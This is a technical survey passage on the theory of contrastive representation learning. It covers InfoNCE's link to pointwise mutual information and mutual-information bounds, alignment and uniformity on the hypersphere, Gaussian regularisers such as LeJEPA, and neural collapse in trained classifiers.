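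A higher temperature makes the probability of *ski* over *beach* too low. At τ = 2 it can be at most 0.73, when the true value is 0.8. A lower temperature makes the probability too high in the one-dimensional model, where it is 0.88 at τ = 1. A second dimension fixes the excess because the two groups no longer have to point in opposite directions. For the same co-occurrence table, the exact solution puts them 113 degrees apart at τ = 1 and 31 degrees apart at τ = 0.1.

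Using one encoder for both sides adds another restriction. The dot product of a unit vector with itself is always 1, the highest possible score. An exact fit therefore requires every item to have the same PMI with itself, and no pair to have a higher PMI than that. The four-word language satisfies this, but real data may not.

### The mutual-information explanation

Van den Oord and colleagues explained the success of their method differently, presenting InfoNCE as a way to maximise mutual information, which is the average PMI over real pairs. Mutual information is zero if the two items are independent, and 0.193 in the four-word language.

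The connection comes from the best possible loss. The ratio r averages one over random candidates, so the ratios of the N − 1 negatives add up to about N − 1. When N is large, the loss is then roughly the average of log(N/r), which equals log N minus the mutual information. For any N and any scores,

mutual information ≥ log N − loss

Lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two embeddings. This fitted the 1988 InfoMax principle that a good representation should preserve as much information about its input as possible.

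The InfoNCE bound on mutual information can't exceed log N, which is 4.85 nats for 128 candidates, because the loss can't be negative. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) found in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the existing bounds of this type all deteriorate when the mutual information is large, with either high bias or high variance. Ryu and colleagues later showed that InfoNCE underestimates mutual information even when the true value doesn't exceed log N. If the true value is 2 bits, four candidates give at most 1.19 bits, although log₂ 4 = 2, and 64 candidates give at most 1.93.

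InfoNCE can recover every PMI and still badly underestimate their average, the mutual information. In the four-word language with two candidates, the best possible scores reproduce every PMI exactly, up to the free term, but give a bound of 0.096, half the true mutual information.

### Better bounds, worse representations

Raising a loose bound might still raise the mutual information. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019), Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues tested whether more mutual information, or a tighter bound on it, makes representations better. They cut images of handwritten digits in half, used the top and bottom halves as positive pairs, and trained a linear classifier to recognise the digit from the embedding of the top half. A linear classifier on the raw pixels got about 85% right, and networks trained on the labels got about 94%.

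They first used encoders that are invertible by design. The input can always be reconstructed from the embedding, so the mutual information is at its maximum whatever the encoder's weights. Training with InfoNCE nevertheless improved the classifier's accuracy. They then trained an encoder of the same type to make the classifier's task as hard as possible, and the classifier's accuracy fell below what it achieved on raw pixels, although the mutual information was unchanged.

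In another experiment, Tschannen and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the score from two embeddings. The simplest multiplied them together with a matrix in between, and the most flexible passed both through a small neural network. They also used a second bound, which doesn't have InfoNCE's ceiling. On that bound, the simplest score gave the lowest value but the best representations, while the most flexible gave the highest value but representations barely better than raw pixels.

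Finally, they trained two types of encoder to the same value of the bound. A convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in an image, clearly outperformed a plain network of about the same size, even though the two did equally well when trained on labels. These experiments used small networks on halves of digit images, but invertible encoders have maximal mutual information by construction, so the experiments with them show that maximal mutual information doesn't guarantee a useful representation.

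These findings are consistent with the ratio result. Mutual information is a single number, and it doesn't change if an invertible encoder scrambles the embeddings. PMI has a separate value for every pair, and when the score is a dot product, matching those values constrains the geometry of the embeddings. That could also explain why the flexible score did badly. A neural network can calculate the PMI from embeddings arranged in almost any way, so training with one does little to make the encoder arrange them usefully.

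The ratio result still holds in cases where the bound on mutual information fails. Van den Oord and colleagues got slightly better speech embeddings (65.5% instead of 64.6%) by taking negatives from the same speaker as the anchor. Tschannen and colleagues proved that with such dependent negatives, the formula may no longer be a lower bound on mutual information. The best score is still a log ratio, but its denominator is the probability of a sound for that speaker, so the speaker's voice no longer helps to identify the real partner.

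Ryu and colleagues' "none of these" option provided a further test, because it greatly improved estimates of mutual information. They trained image encoders on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and measured a linear classifier's accuracy. Accuracy was 65.98% with InfoNCE and 65.74% with the extra option, so the better estimates didn't help. Another loss had the same optimal ratio but reached only 4.33%, probably because it was hard to optimise.

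### How well short vectors can fit PMI

The derivations allow any score for any pair, but practical models use dot products of vectors with a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions. For a CLIP-like model, Uesaka and colleagues bounded the effect of an imperfect fit on a classifier built by averaging the caption embeddings for each category. If every score is within Δ of PMI plus a constant, the classifier's cross-entropy differs by at most 2Δ from what exact scores would give.

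Li and colleagues calculated how much dot products of D-dimensional embeddings must lose. They write PMI as a sum of patterns, each the product of a function of a and a function of b:

PMI(a,b) = σ₁ψ₁(a)φ₁(b) + σ₂ψ₂(a)φ₂(b) + …

This is the continuous version of an SVD, with the strengths σ in decreasing order. Keeping the first D terms gives a D-dimensional embedding for each side. The lowest contrastive loss that D dimensions can reach exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times the sum of σ² over the dropped terms. Halving this bound takes about twice as many dimensions if σ² for the i-th pattern falls as 1/i², and about 1.4 times as many if it falls as 1/i³. Unit-length embeddings need at most two extra dimensions to produce the same scores.

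The theorem assumes that PMI is continuous and that no probability ratio exceeds a fixed limit. On the bounded domains it covers, continuity excludes pairs that can never occur together, since their PMI would be minus infinity.

Li and colleagues also describe data for which few dimensions are enough. Each pair belongs to one of K hidden classes, the anchor reveals the class, and the two items are independent given the class. Anchors in the same class then have the same PMI with every candidate, so there are at most K distinct patterns of PMI. In one exact solution, the anchor's embedding lists the probability of each class given the anchor. The candidate's embedding lists, for each class, the log of the factor by which the candidate changes that class's probability.

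The four-word language fits this description, with mountain and sea as its classes. *Snow* as an anchor gets the vector (1, 0), and *ski* as a candidate gets (log 1.6, log 0.4), because *ski* raises the probability of mountain from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers that of sea from 0.5 to 0.2. Their dot product is log 1.6 = 0.470, which is exactly their PMI.

Without such structure, the guarantee is much weaker. Suppose each item consists of 100 numbers and PMI changes at most in proportion to changes in those numbers. The number of dimensions that Li and colleagues prove sufficient then grows by a factor of 2⁵⁰ each time the permitted error is halved. Embeddings with several hundred dimensions work in practice presumably because real data have far more structure than this example assumes.

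The bound shows that good short embeddings exist, but trained embeddings may not consist of the first D patterns, because the contrastive loss measures how far the model's conditional probabilities are from the true ones rather than squared error. The loss is also more sensitive to negatives that are hard to distinguish from the real partner. When such negatives are rare, the model may learn only the few features it needs to pick out the real partner. *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* therefore uses no negatives. It estimates PMI with a generative model, as log P(b|a) − log P(b), and trains the dot products to match a weighted version of that estimate.

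## Spreading embeddings over a hypersphere, 2020

Another way to explain why contrastive learning works is to look at what the loss does to the embeddings, instead of mutual information. In *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, Wang and Isola (2020) proved that InfoNCE with very many negatives splits into one part that pulls positive pairs together and another that spreads all the embeddings evenly over the unit hypersphere.

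### Why the embeddings have length one

Fixing the length of the vectors prevents a model from lowering its loss just by making them longer. Doubling every vector would quadruple every score. If real pairs already scored higher than random ones, the softmax would then give them more probability, even though no vector had changed direction.

Wang and Isola also mention that fixed-length vectors make training more stable, and that a sphere suits linear classifiers. A tight cluster on a sphere forms a cap, which a flat cut can always separate from everything else. In ordinary space, a flat cut can't separate a cluster surrounded by other clusters. They add that nobody has rigorously explained why the hypersphere works so well.

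### Measuring alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola define one loss for each property, writing f(x) for the embedding of x:

alignment loss = average of |f(x) − f(y)|^α over positive pairs

uniformity loss = log of the average of exp(−t |f(x) − f(y)|²) over independent pairs

α and t are positive numbers, and both are often 2. For vectors of length one, the squared distance between f(x) and f(y) is 2 − 2 f(x)·f(y). With α = 2, lowering the alignment loss is therefore the same as raising the average dot product of positive pairs.

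The exponential in the uniformity loss is the Gaussian potential, which equals 1 when two embeddings coincide and falls quickly as they move apart. The loss is 0 if all the embeddings coincide. In high dimensions, its minimum is close to −2t because most pairs of evenly spread vectors are nearly at right angles.

The average dot product of independent pairs is a simpler measure, but it cannot show how evenly the embeddings are spread. It equals the squared length of the average embedding, so it is zero for any arrangement centred on the origin, whether the embeddings are spread evenly or split equally between two opposite points. On a circle with t = 2, the average Gaussian potential is 0.21 for the even spread and 0.50 for the split.

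Only the uniform distribution minimises the average Gaussian potential. Any other distribution equals the uniform one plus a difference that sums to zero. Every point on the sphere has the same average potential with the uniform distribution, so the interaction between the uniform distribution and the difference is zero. The average potential is therefore that of the uniform distribution plus the interaction of the difference with itself. For the Gaussian potential, this self-interaction is positive unless the difference is zero everywhere. For the dot product, it can also be zero for non-uniform distributions, such as the two opposite points.

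### What InfoNCE becomes with many negatives

With M negatives, the loss for a positive pair (x, y) is

−f(x)·f(y)/τ + log [ exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) + sum over negatives of exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ) ]

Subtracting log M divides everything inside the logarithm by M. The positive pair's share there is at most exp(1/τ)/M, which vanishes as M grows, and the sum over negatives becomes an average over the data. The loss minus log M therefore approaches

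−(1/τ) × average of f(x)·f(y) over positive pairs + average over x of log [ average over x⁻ of exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ) ]

Perfect alignment, where the two members of each positive pair have the same embedding, minimises the first term. A perfectly uniform distribution of embeddings minimises the second, if some encoder can produce one.

The second term resembles the uniformity loss with t = 1/(2τ), except that the logarithm is between the two averages instead of outside both. Wang and Isola prove that this doesn't change the minimiser. When the term is minimised, the inner average is the same for every embedding, so the logarithm can move outside both averages. Moving it inside both would change the minimiser, because the term would then reduce to the average dot product.

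The error from using M negatives instead of infinitely many shrinks as M^(−1/2), so quadrupling the number of negatives halves it. But the proof's error bound also contains a factor of exp(1/τ), which is 1.6 million at τ = 0.07, a temperature that worked well in the paper's experiments. Even 65,536 negatives reduce the bound only by a factor of 256, so it guarantees little at such temperatures.

### Tests on 523 encoders

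Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10 (small photographs), 64 on NYU-Depth-V2 (indoor scenes with measured depths), 45 on ImageNet-100 (photographs from 100 categories) and 108 on BookCorpus (sentences from books). They varied the temperature, the number of dimensions, the length of training and the weights of the three losses. On all four datasets, encoders that scored well on both alignment and uniformity tended to do well on the test tasks.

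They also trained encoders on the alignment and uniformity losses instead of InfoNCE. The table compares the best encoder of each kind and includes a run on the full ImageNet.

| Task | Contrastive loss only | Alignment and uniformity only |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 categories | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| Depth (squared error, lower is better) | 0.7024 | 0.7014 |
| ImageNet-100 categories | 72.80% | 74.60% |
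| ImageNet categories | 67.5% | 67.69% |
| Movie review sentiment | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| Customer review sentiment | 83.86% | 80.95% |

The two losses did clearly better on ImageNet-100 but clearly worse on text. The difference in depth prediction was tiny and reversed when the predictor used an earlier layer of the network. The text encoders were also further from the theorem's assumptions. Their positive pairs were neighbouring sentences, each sentence in a pair had its own encoder, and the method normalised the embeddings only for testing.

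To test whether alignment and uniformity cause good performance or only correlate with it across encoders, Wang and Isola took an STL-10 encoder they had trained at too high a temperature, 2.5, and continued its training in three ways. Improving either property alone made the other property and accuracy worse, while improving both steadily raised accuracy. This is good evidence that both properties matter, but it doesn't show that they are enough for good performance, because the encoder's earlier training had already arranged its embeddings.

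### Swapping images without changing the loss

On a finite dataset, no encoder can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform. Perfect alignment maps all views of an image to one point, and a finite number of points can't cover a sphere. At best, the encoder can spread these points as evenly as their number allows.

Suppose the dataset contains ten equally common images, no two of which share a view. An encoder maps all the views of each image to its own point, and the ten points are evenly spread. If we swap the points of a cat and a car, positive pairs still coincide and the ten points stay in the same places, so the loss is unchanged. All 3.6 million ways of assigning the images to the points give the same loss, including those where every cat is surrounded by cars.

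*Chaos is a Ladder* (2022) made this argument against treating alignment and uniformity as a full explanation, and *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) restated it. If images from K equally common categories are mapped to random points, a classifier's accuracy is at most slightly above the chance level of 1/K.

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, proved a more general version for two categories. If different inputs have no views in common and there are many more inputs than dimensions, we can shuffle any encoder's embeddings so that its contrastive loss is no higher but a linear classifier does little better than chance. With that many inputs, a linear classifier can split the points in only a small fraction of all possible ways, so it is unlikely to separate the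 categories well after a random shuffle. For embeddings of length one, the proof also requires the same random changes, such as crops and colour shifts, to apply to every input.

They illustrated the result with inputs made of plus and minus ones. The first few numbers determine the label, and each view shrinks all the others by a random factor. The first two rows below show encoders they constructed, and the other rows show trained ones.

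| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4.939 | 100% |
| Shuffled | 4.939 | 50% |
| Neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Neural network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Of the three trained encoders, the linear one has the worst loss and the best accuracy. Shrinking a number doesn't change its sign, so a neural network can use the signs in a view to identify exactly which input it came from, and can then place that input anywhere. A linear encoder can't compute signs, so it can't produce most of the bad arrangements.

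Saunshi and colleagues found similar behaviour on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They added a few random-looking pixels to each photograph, so that every view could be traced to its source. Two types of network, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, reached a much lower contrastive loss than a convolutional network, but their accuracy fell close to chance. The convolutional network did not use the added pixels and still classified well. Even without such pixels, a classifier matched views to their source among the 5,000 photographs in a category more than 99.5% of the time. Ordinary views therefore seem to overlap very little, and the type of network probably helps determine whether the embeddings end up in a useful arrangement.

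Nguyen (2025), in *Graph Contrastive Learning via Spectral Graph Alignment*, proposes adding a term to the loss that compares neighbourhoods directly. The term links the most similar embeddings within each of two sets of views and penalises differences between the two networks of links. This improved results on molecules and social networks. But the term can't determine which items should be neighbours, because any perfectly aligned encoder produces the same links for both sets, however we shuffle its embeddings among the items.

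### Where co-occurrence enters the loss

The shuffled encoders are consistent with the result that InfoNCE's best scores equal PMI plus a constant for each anchor. If N equally common images share no views, two views of the same image have a PMI of log N, and views of different images have a PMI of minus infinity. Every pair of different images has the same PMI, so swapping two images leaves the PMI table unchanged. The learner can't recover which images are similar because the co-occurrences contain no information about similarity.

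In the four-word language, every word sometimes occurs with every other, so perfect alignment would put all four at one point. At τ = 1 and in the limit of many negatives, the loss after subtracting log M would then be 0. Spacing the words evenly around a circle gives −0.060 at best. The minimum is −0.193, the negative of the mutual information. The exact fit to the PMIs reaches this minimum with *snow* and *ski* at one point and *beach* and *surf* at another, 113 degrees away, so the best embeddings are neither perfectly aligned nor perfectly uniform.

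Swapping *ski* with *beach* now changes the loss. The uniformity term stays the same because it depends only on the overall distribution of embeddings, and each point still holds two words. But the average dot product of positive pairs falls from 0.72 to 0.31, so the loss rises from −0.193 to 0.223. Joint probabilities enter the loss only through the alignment term, which can distinguish between arrangements if some pairs co-occur more often than others. Suitably graded co-occurrence probabilities can determine the arrangement completely.

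### From a uniform sphere to a Gaussian

Some methods use no negatives and control the distribution of the embeddings directly. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, pull the views of an image together and push the distribution of all embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. This target is closely related to the uniform distribution on the sphere, because the direction of such a Gaussian vector is uniform and, in d dimensions, its length is usually close to √d.

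Balestriero and LeCun justify this target by its usefulness for unknown future tasks. If embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, there is always some task on which a regularised linear classifier has a larger systematic error. For two kinds of nonlinear predictor, they prove that the isotropic Gaussian is the best distribution with a given total variance. Their regulariser, SIGReg, projects the embeddings onto random directions and compares each projection with a one-dimensional Gaussian. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the batch size and the number of dimensions. A large vision transformer trained this way reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier.

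*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) proves that if the embeddings are Gaussian and the batch size grows without limit, InfoNCE becomes an alignment loss plus terms that depend only on the embeddings' covariance, which describes how their coordinates vary together.

Replacing the sphere with a Gaussian doesn't solve the problem of swapped images. If images share no views, swapping the embeddings of two images still changes neither the alignment nor the overall distribution.

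Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that SIGReg doesn't reliably enforce its target, an isotropic Gaussian. They confined batches of 256 embeddings to 48 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. All of these batches passed as isotropic Gaussian, and 90% still passed when confined to 32 dimensions. Using more random directions didn't help because the batches were too small. With 48 dimensions, the variance along a random direction differs from its target by about as much as it would by chance in a batch of 256. A batch of 1,024 was large enough to reveal the missing dimensions.

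Das and Chaudhari also argue that the isotropic Gaussian target conflicts with alignment. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. But when an ambiguous image's views point in different directions, shortening their vectors brings them closer together, which lowers the alignment loss. Das and Chaudhari tested this on ImageNet-100 by replacing SIGReg with separate penalties on lengths and directions. Accuracy rose from 78.92% to 79.98% when they also required lengths and directions to be independent, and to 81.00% without that requirement. On the full ImageNet, their final method, PolarReg, matched LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data and ended 1.8 points higher. Balestriero and LeCun's argument about linear classifiers covers the worst possible task, but natural tasks may benefit from uneven embeddings.

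### What a Gaussian test guarantees about InfoNCE

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Gaussianization*, asked how much we can learn about the contrastive loss from a Gaussian test. They average the unit-length embeddings of two views, multiply the average by a random length drawn from the length distribution of Gaussian vectors, and test whether the resulting vectors are Gaussian. If the embeddings of the two views differ, their average is shorter than one, so the test detects misalignment as well as uneven spread. The loss based on this test, J, is zero exactly when the embeddings are perfectly aligned and uniform, the same condition that minimizes InfoNCE with unlimited negatives.

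A small test loss J guarantees that InfoNCE is close to its minimum. The excess is at most 9.1 √J/τ plus a term roughly proportional to J when J is very small. The square root is unavoidable for a broad class of such tests, because when a small fraction p of pairs is misaligned, InfoNCE rises in proportion to p but the test loss rises only in proportion to p². The bound is loose in practice. For the InfoNCE encoders in the main experiment, it is about 2.8, while the excess implied by the measured values is about 0.1.

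Adding an explicit alignment loss can remove the square root, making the excess at most proportional to the combined loss, but this depends on how the method measures uniformity. Zhao and colleagues prove that a Gaussian potential works if and only if t is at least 1/(2τ), the value that appears in Wang and Isola's theorem. Matching only the average and covariance never works, because embeddings spread equally over the two ends of every coordinate axis have the right average and covariance but occupy only a few points. In trained encoders with τ = 0.2, the remaining unevenness was 0.29 with this matching, compared with about 0.02 for InfoNCE and for a Gaussian potential with t = 2.5.

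Away from the minimum, the Gaussian test can give a low loss to embeddings that InfoNCE would penalise. Zhao and colleagues generated pairs of views with the same content but independent styles. Style has no effect on which views occur together, so it doesn't appear in the PMI table. Encoders trained with InfoNCE discarded style, but those trained on the Gaussian test alone kept some of it. If the content is unevenly spread, adding independent noise to each view blurs the distribution and makes it look more uniform. A little noise lowers the test loss more than the resulting misalignment raises it.

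A large enough weight on alignment removes the style. In LeJEPA, the required balance between alignment and SIGReg depends on the batch size, because the standard code multiplies SIGReg by the number of images in the batch. Encoders began to keep style at a SIGReg weight between 0.1 and 0.2 with 64 images per batch, and between 0.01 and 0.02 with 1,024, so a setting that works for small batches can fail for large ones.

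The Gaussian test was harder to optimise even with enough weight on alignment. Zhao and colleagues trained encoders on a combination of J and an alignment loss, and the combined loss reached 0.0036. Encoders trained with InfoNCE scored 0.0017 on the same combination without ever training on it.

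## Neural collapse in trained classifiers, 2020 to 2022

Image classifiers are predictive learners with a fixed list of labels. Their loss never compares two images directly, yet their embeddings end up in an even more regular arrangement than those of contrastive learners. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, discovered this arrangement and called the process that leads to it neural collapse.

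Neural collapse concerns the last two stages of the network. The layers before the last one convert an image into an embedding h. The last layer stores a weight vector w and a bias b for each class, and computes the class's score as w · h + b. A softmax then converts the scores to probabilities. Apart from the bias, this is the same set-up as word2vec's, with images in place of words and classes in place of contexts.

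### Training past zero error

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, using three types of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. For each combination they tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the network with the lowest final test error, so their measurements come from 21 networks. Every class had the same number of training images.

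Training lasted 300 or 350 passes through the data and continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The cross-entropy can still fall then, because a network that gives the correct class a probability of 90% can raise that probability to 99%. Four things happened during this phase.

| Property | What happens | How Papyan and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|---|
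| Variability collapse | All training images of a class converge to one embedding | Spread within classes relative to spread between classes |
| Simplex ETF | The class means become equally long, with the same, largest possible angle between every two | Variation in their lengths and cosines, and the distance of the cosines from −1/(K−1) |
| Self-duality | Each class's weight vector lines up with its class mean | Distance between the weights and the means, after rescaling both |
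| Nearest class centre | The network chooses the class with the nearest mean | Share of test images on which the network and this rule disagree |

All these measures fell as training went on. The class means are measured from the average of all embeddings, so they add up to zero, which determines the angle between them. If K vectors of length one have the same cosine c between every two, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c. Setting this to zero gives c = −1/(K−1). A lower value is impossible because the squared length would be negative. Three vectors are 120 degrees apart, and four point to the corners of a tetrahedron, 109.5 degrees apart. The angle is 96.4 degrees for ten classes (c = −0.111) and almost a right angle for 1,000 classes (c = −0.001).

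The nearest-centre rule follows from the other three properties. The squared distance from an embedding h to a class mean μ is |h|² − 2 h · μ + |μ|². If all the means have the same length, the nearest mean is the one with the largest dot product with h, and the weights give the same dot products up to scale. Papyan and colleagues also proved that self-duality follows from variability collapse and the simplex ETF. Their proof covers squared error and the classifier that gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches when the embeddings are fixed.

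Test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 networks between the point of (almost) zero training error and the end of training. The median gain was 0.35 percentage points and the largest was 3.0. Two of the three decreases were on ImageNet, where a DenseNet's accuracy fell from 65.04% to 62.38%. The networks also became more robust. Papyan and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a test image that would alter the network's prediction, and divided the size of that change by the size of the image. The median increase in this ratio was 0.025 and the mean was 0.245, so a few networks account for most of the gain. Accuracy and robustness improved while the embeddings collapsed, but the study doesn't show that the collapse caused the improvements.

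### Why the embeddings form a simplex

A simplex ETF is a good arrangement of class means for telling classes apart. Suppose each embedding is its class mean plus a little random noise, and no mean has length greater than one. Almost all errors then come from confusing the two classes whose means are closest, and the simplex ETF makes the smallest distance between means as large as possible. Papyan and colleagues proved that it is the only optimal arrangement as the noise vanishes, though this doesn't explain how training reaches it.

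The standard explanation uses a simplification called the unconstrained-features model. A large network can fit almost any labelling of its training data, so the model ignores the layers that produce the embeddings and treats each training image's embedding as a set of free numbers. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, minimise

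average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2) × total squared length of the weight vectors + (λ_H/2) × total squared length of the embeddings

The last two terms are weight decay, which penalizes large values to keep the vectors from growing without limit. Each class also has a bias, with an optional separate penalty.

Variability collapse is the easiest property to derive. If we hold the weights fixed, the loss is the same function of the embedding for every image in a class. Weight decay makes this function strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point, and all of the class's embeddings end up there.

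The weight vectors must also add up to zero. Adding the same vector to all of them changes all of an image's scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Among these equivalent solutions, the one whose vectors add up to zero has the smallest total squared length.

To find the angles, consider the table of scores with a row for each class's embedding and a column for each class's weights. The smallest weight decay penalty for embeddings and weights that produce a given table is proportional to the sum of the table's singular values. Both this penalty and the cross-entropy are convex, so averaging several tables with the same loss can't increase the loss. When all classes are equally common, renaming them doesn't change the loss. So if we rename the classes of the best table in every possible way and average the results, the average is at least as good. All the diagonal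 entries of that average are equal, and so are all the entries off the diagonal. The best table is unique, so it must equal this average. Its rows add up to zero, so it is a multiple of the table with 1 − 1/K on the diagonal and −1/K everywhere else.

For four classes, the table has 0.75 on the diagonal and −0.25 everywhere else. The eigenvector with equal entries has eigenvalue zero, and the other three have eigenvalue one. To write this table as dot products with the smallest total squared length, the weights and embeddings must use the same vectors, built by multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. The Gram matrix of these vectors is therefore the table itself. Each vector has a squared length of 0.75 and each pair has a dot product of −0.25, so the cosine between any two is −1/3 and the four vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

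Weight decay affects only the scale. With one image per class, a loss that sums the four cross-entropies, and both penalties set to 0.01, the best table is 5.98 times the one above and gives the correct class a probability of 99.25%. Lowering both penalties to 0.001 raises the probability to 99.925% and makes the vectors 18% longer, but the angles stay the same.

Zhu and colleagues proved that every global minimum is a simplex ETF if the classes are balanced and the embeddings have at least K dimensions. With more than K dimensions, every local minimum is also global. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss curves downwards in some direction, so gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) applies the same simplification to squared error and finds that it also preserves collapse.

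Real networks apply weight decay to all their parameters, whereas the model penalizes the embeddings directly. Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods on a ResNet18 and found similar collapse. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.42% with ordinary weight decay and 77.92% with the model's version, and the difference on handwritten digits was 0.03 points. They also fixed the last layer as a simplex ETF before training. Accuracy was as good as with trained weights, as the theory predicts, since the final arrangement is known in advance up to rotation.

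One experiment replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. Networks large enough to memorise these labels still collapsed, mapping images that had only a random label in common to the same point. Collapse therefore doesn't require the classes to have any visual basis.

### The label table as a co-occurrence table

With one-hot labels, each image's row in the co-occurrence table of images and labels has a single non-zero entry. If there are K equally common classes, an image's PMI is log K with its own label and minus infinity with any other. Because the labels are equally common, predictive and contrastive learners have the same targets, up to a constant.

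No finite vectors can match a PMI of minus infinity, so a classifier can't recover the PMI values. Instead, it recovers the table of labels, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for the others, after subtracting 1/K from every entry. This centred table has K − 1 non-zero singular values, all equal, so an embedding with K − 1 dimensions keeps every pattern in the table at equal strength. The simplex ETF is therefore a faithful factorisation of the centred table, up to scale.

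Weight decay also keeps word2vec from arbitrarily stretching one set of vectors and shrinking the other. The penalty is lowest when the two sets are balanced, which fixes the Gram matrix of the embeddings.

But the faithful factorisation contains no information about which classes are similar. Suppose we train a classifier on photographs, each with one of the labels *snow*, *ski*, *beach* and *surf*. A photograph labelled *snow* is never also labelled *ski* or *beach*. The classifier therefore places *snow* 109.5 degrees from both, although the word co-occurrences put *snow* and *ski* at the same point. Swapping the points of *ski* and *beach* leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, as it did for images that share no views.

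The photographs may well show that snow and skiing belong together, and the early layers may represent this. The unconstrained-features model omits this relationship because it replaces those layers with free parameters. If annotators labelled the same snowy slope sometimes *snow* and sometimes *ski*, the labels would be soft and the table would include the similarity between the two classes. Similarly, in language models, different texts can share possible next words.

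### When some classes are more common

The simplex ETF depends on the classes being equally common. In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) derived the geometry that replaces it when some classes are more common than others. They looked for the shortest weights and embeddings that score every image's correct class at least 1 higher than any other class. This describes the limit of very weak weight decay, where only the directions and relative lengths of the vectors matter.

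Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved that, when all common classes have one size and all rare classes another, the best scores are still 1 − 1/K for the correct class and −1/K for the others, however much the two sizes differ. The table of scores now has more rows for common classes than for rare ones, so its singular values differ. If common classes have R times as many images as rare ones, the patterns that separate common classes from each other are √R times as strong as those that separate rare ones. They call the resulting arrangement SELI, for simplex-encoded-labels interpolation. Images of a class still share one point, but the lengths and angles depend on how common the classes are.

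The table below applies their formulas to ten classes, five common and five rare.

| Images per common class for each image per rare class | Length of common classes' weights relative to rare ones | Angle between two rare classes' weights | Angle between two rare classes' embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 96.4° | 96.4° |
| 10 | 1.63 | 88.1° | 100.8° |
| 100 | 2.40 | 70.2° | 103.2° |

Common classes get longer weight vectors and shorter embeddings. The penalty counts one weight vector per class but one embedding per image, so a longer weight vector lowers the total penalty if it allows many embeddings to be short. The weights of rare classes move closer together while their embeddings move slightly apart, so weights and class means no longer align. As R grows without limit, the angle between the weights of rare classes shrinks to zero. Fang and colleagues had observed this merging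 in 2021 and called it minority collapse.

Unequal classes also make the strength of weight decay matter. With more than two classes, no fixed amount of weight decay produces SELI exactly, because that would require all the singular values to be equal. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained two types of network on three image datasets with values of R up to 100. The networks moved towards SELI and were consistently closer to it than to the simplex ETF. But they converged more slowly when the classes were more unequal, and the embeddings fitted SELI less well than the weights did.

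The SELI geometry depends on how frequent each class is, but it still does not reflect how similar the classes are. Any two rare classes are equally far apart, so if cats, dogs and lorries are all rare, cats are as far from dogs as from lorries.

### Test images and new tasks

Zhu and colleagues' results gave reasons to doubt Papyan and colleagues' suggestion that neural collapse helps explain why networks do well on new images. Networks trained with three different optimisation methods all collapsed but differed notably in test accuracy, and a network trained on random labels can collapse even though it has learned nothing that could help it label new images.

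Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, made the objection precise by separating collapse on training images from collapse on test images. Strong test collapse means that every new image lands on the point of its most probable class. Their definition requires this for every size of training set, so a network that met it would classify new images as well as possible after training on only ten. Weak test collapse only requires each new image to land on one of the K points, even if it is the wrong one.

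They trained three types of network on five datasets until the training loss was close to zero. The spread of test embeddings within classes never became negligible and was much larger than the spread of training embeddings. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the weak form also failed. Even the training embeddings kept a noticeable spread in some cases, including VGG networks on CIFAR-10.

Hui and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more images, the test embeddings became more concentrated but the training embeddings became less so. They note that they stopped training at a fixed loss, and the training embeddings might collapse completely at every size if training continued forever. Still, the experiment shows that a network with more collapsed training embeddings isn't necessarily better on new images.

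Complete test collapse would also make embeddings nearly useless for finer distinctions. Suppose a network learns to separate ten kinds of image into two groups of five, such as animals and objects. If it maps every image to one of two points, a classifier that uses these embeddings can identify at most one kind per point, so its accuracy on the ten kinds can't exceed 20%.

Since test embeddings don't collapse completely, Hui and colleagues tested whether partial collapse does similar harm. They trained a ResNet18 to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal, using 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, and saved copies of it during training. They then retrained each copy on 10,000 other images to tell all eight kinds apart. Copies with more collapsed training embeddings reached lower accuracy. The same happened with a smaller network that first learned to separate odd from even digits and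 then to recognise each digit. The more collapsed copies had also trained for longer, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of collapse.

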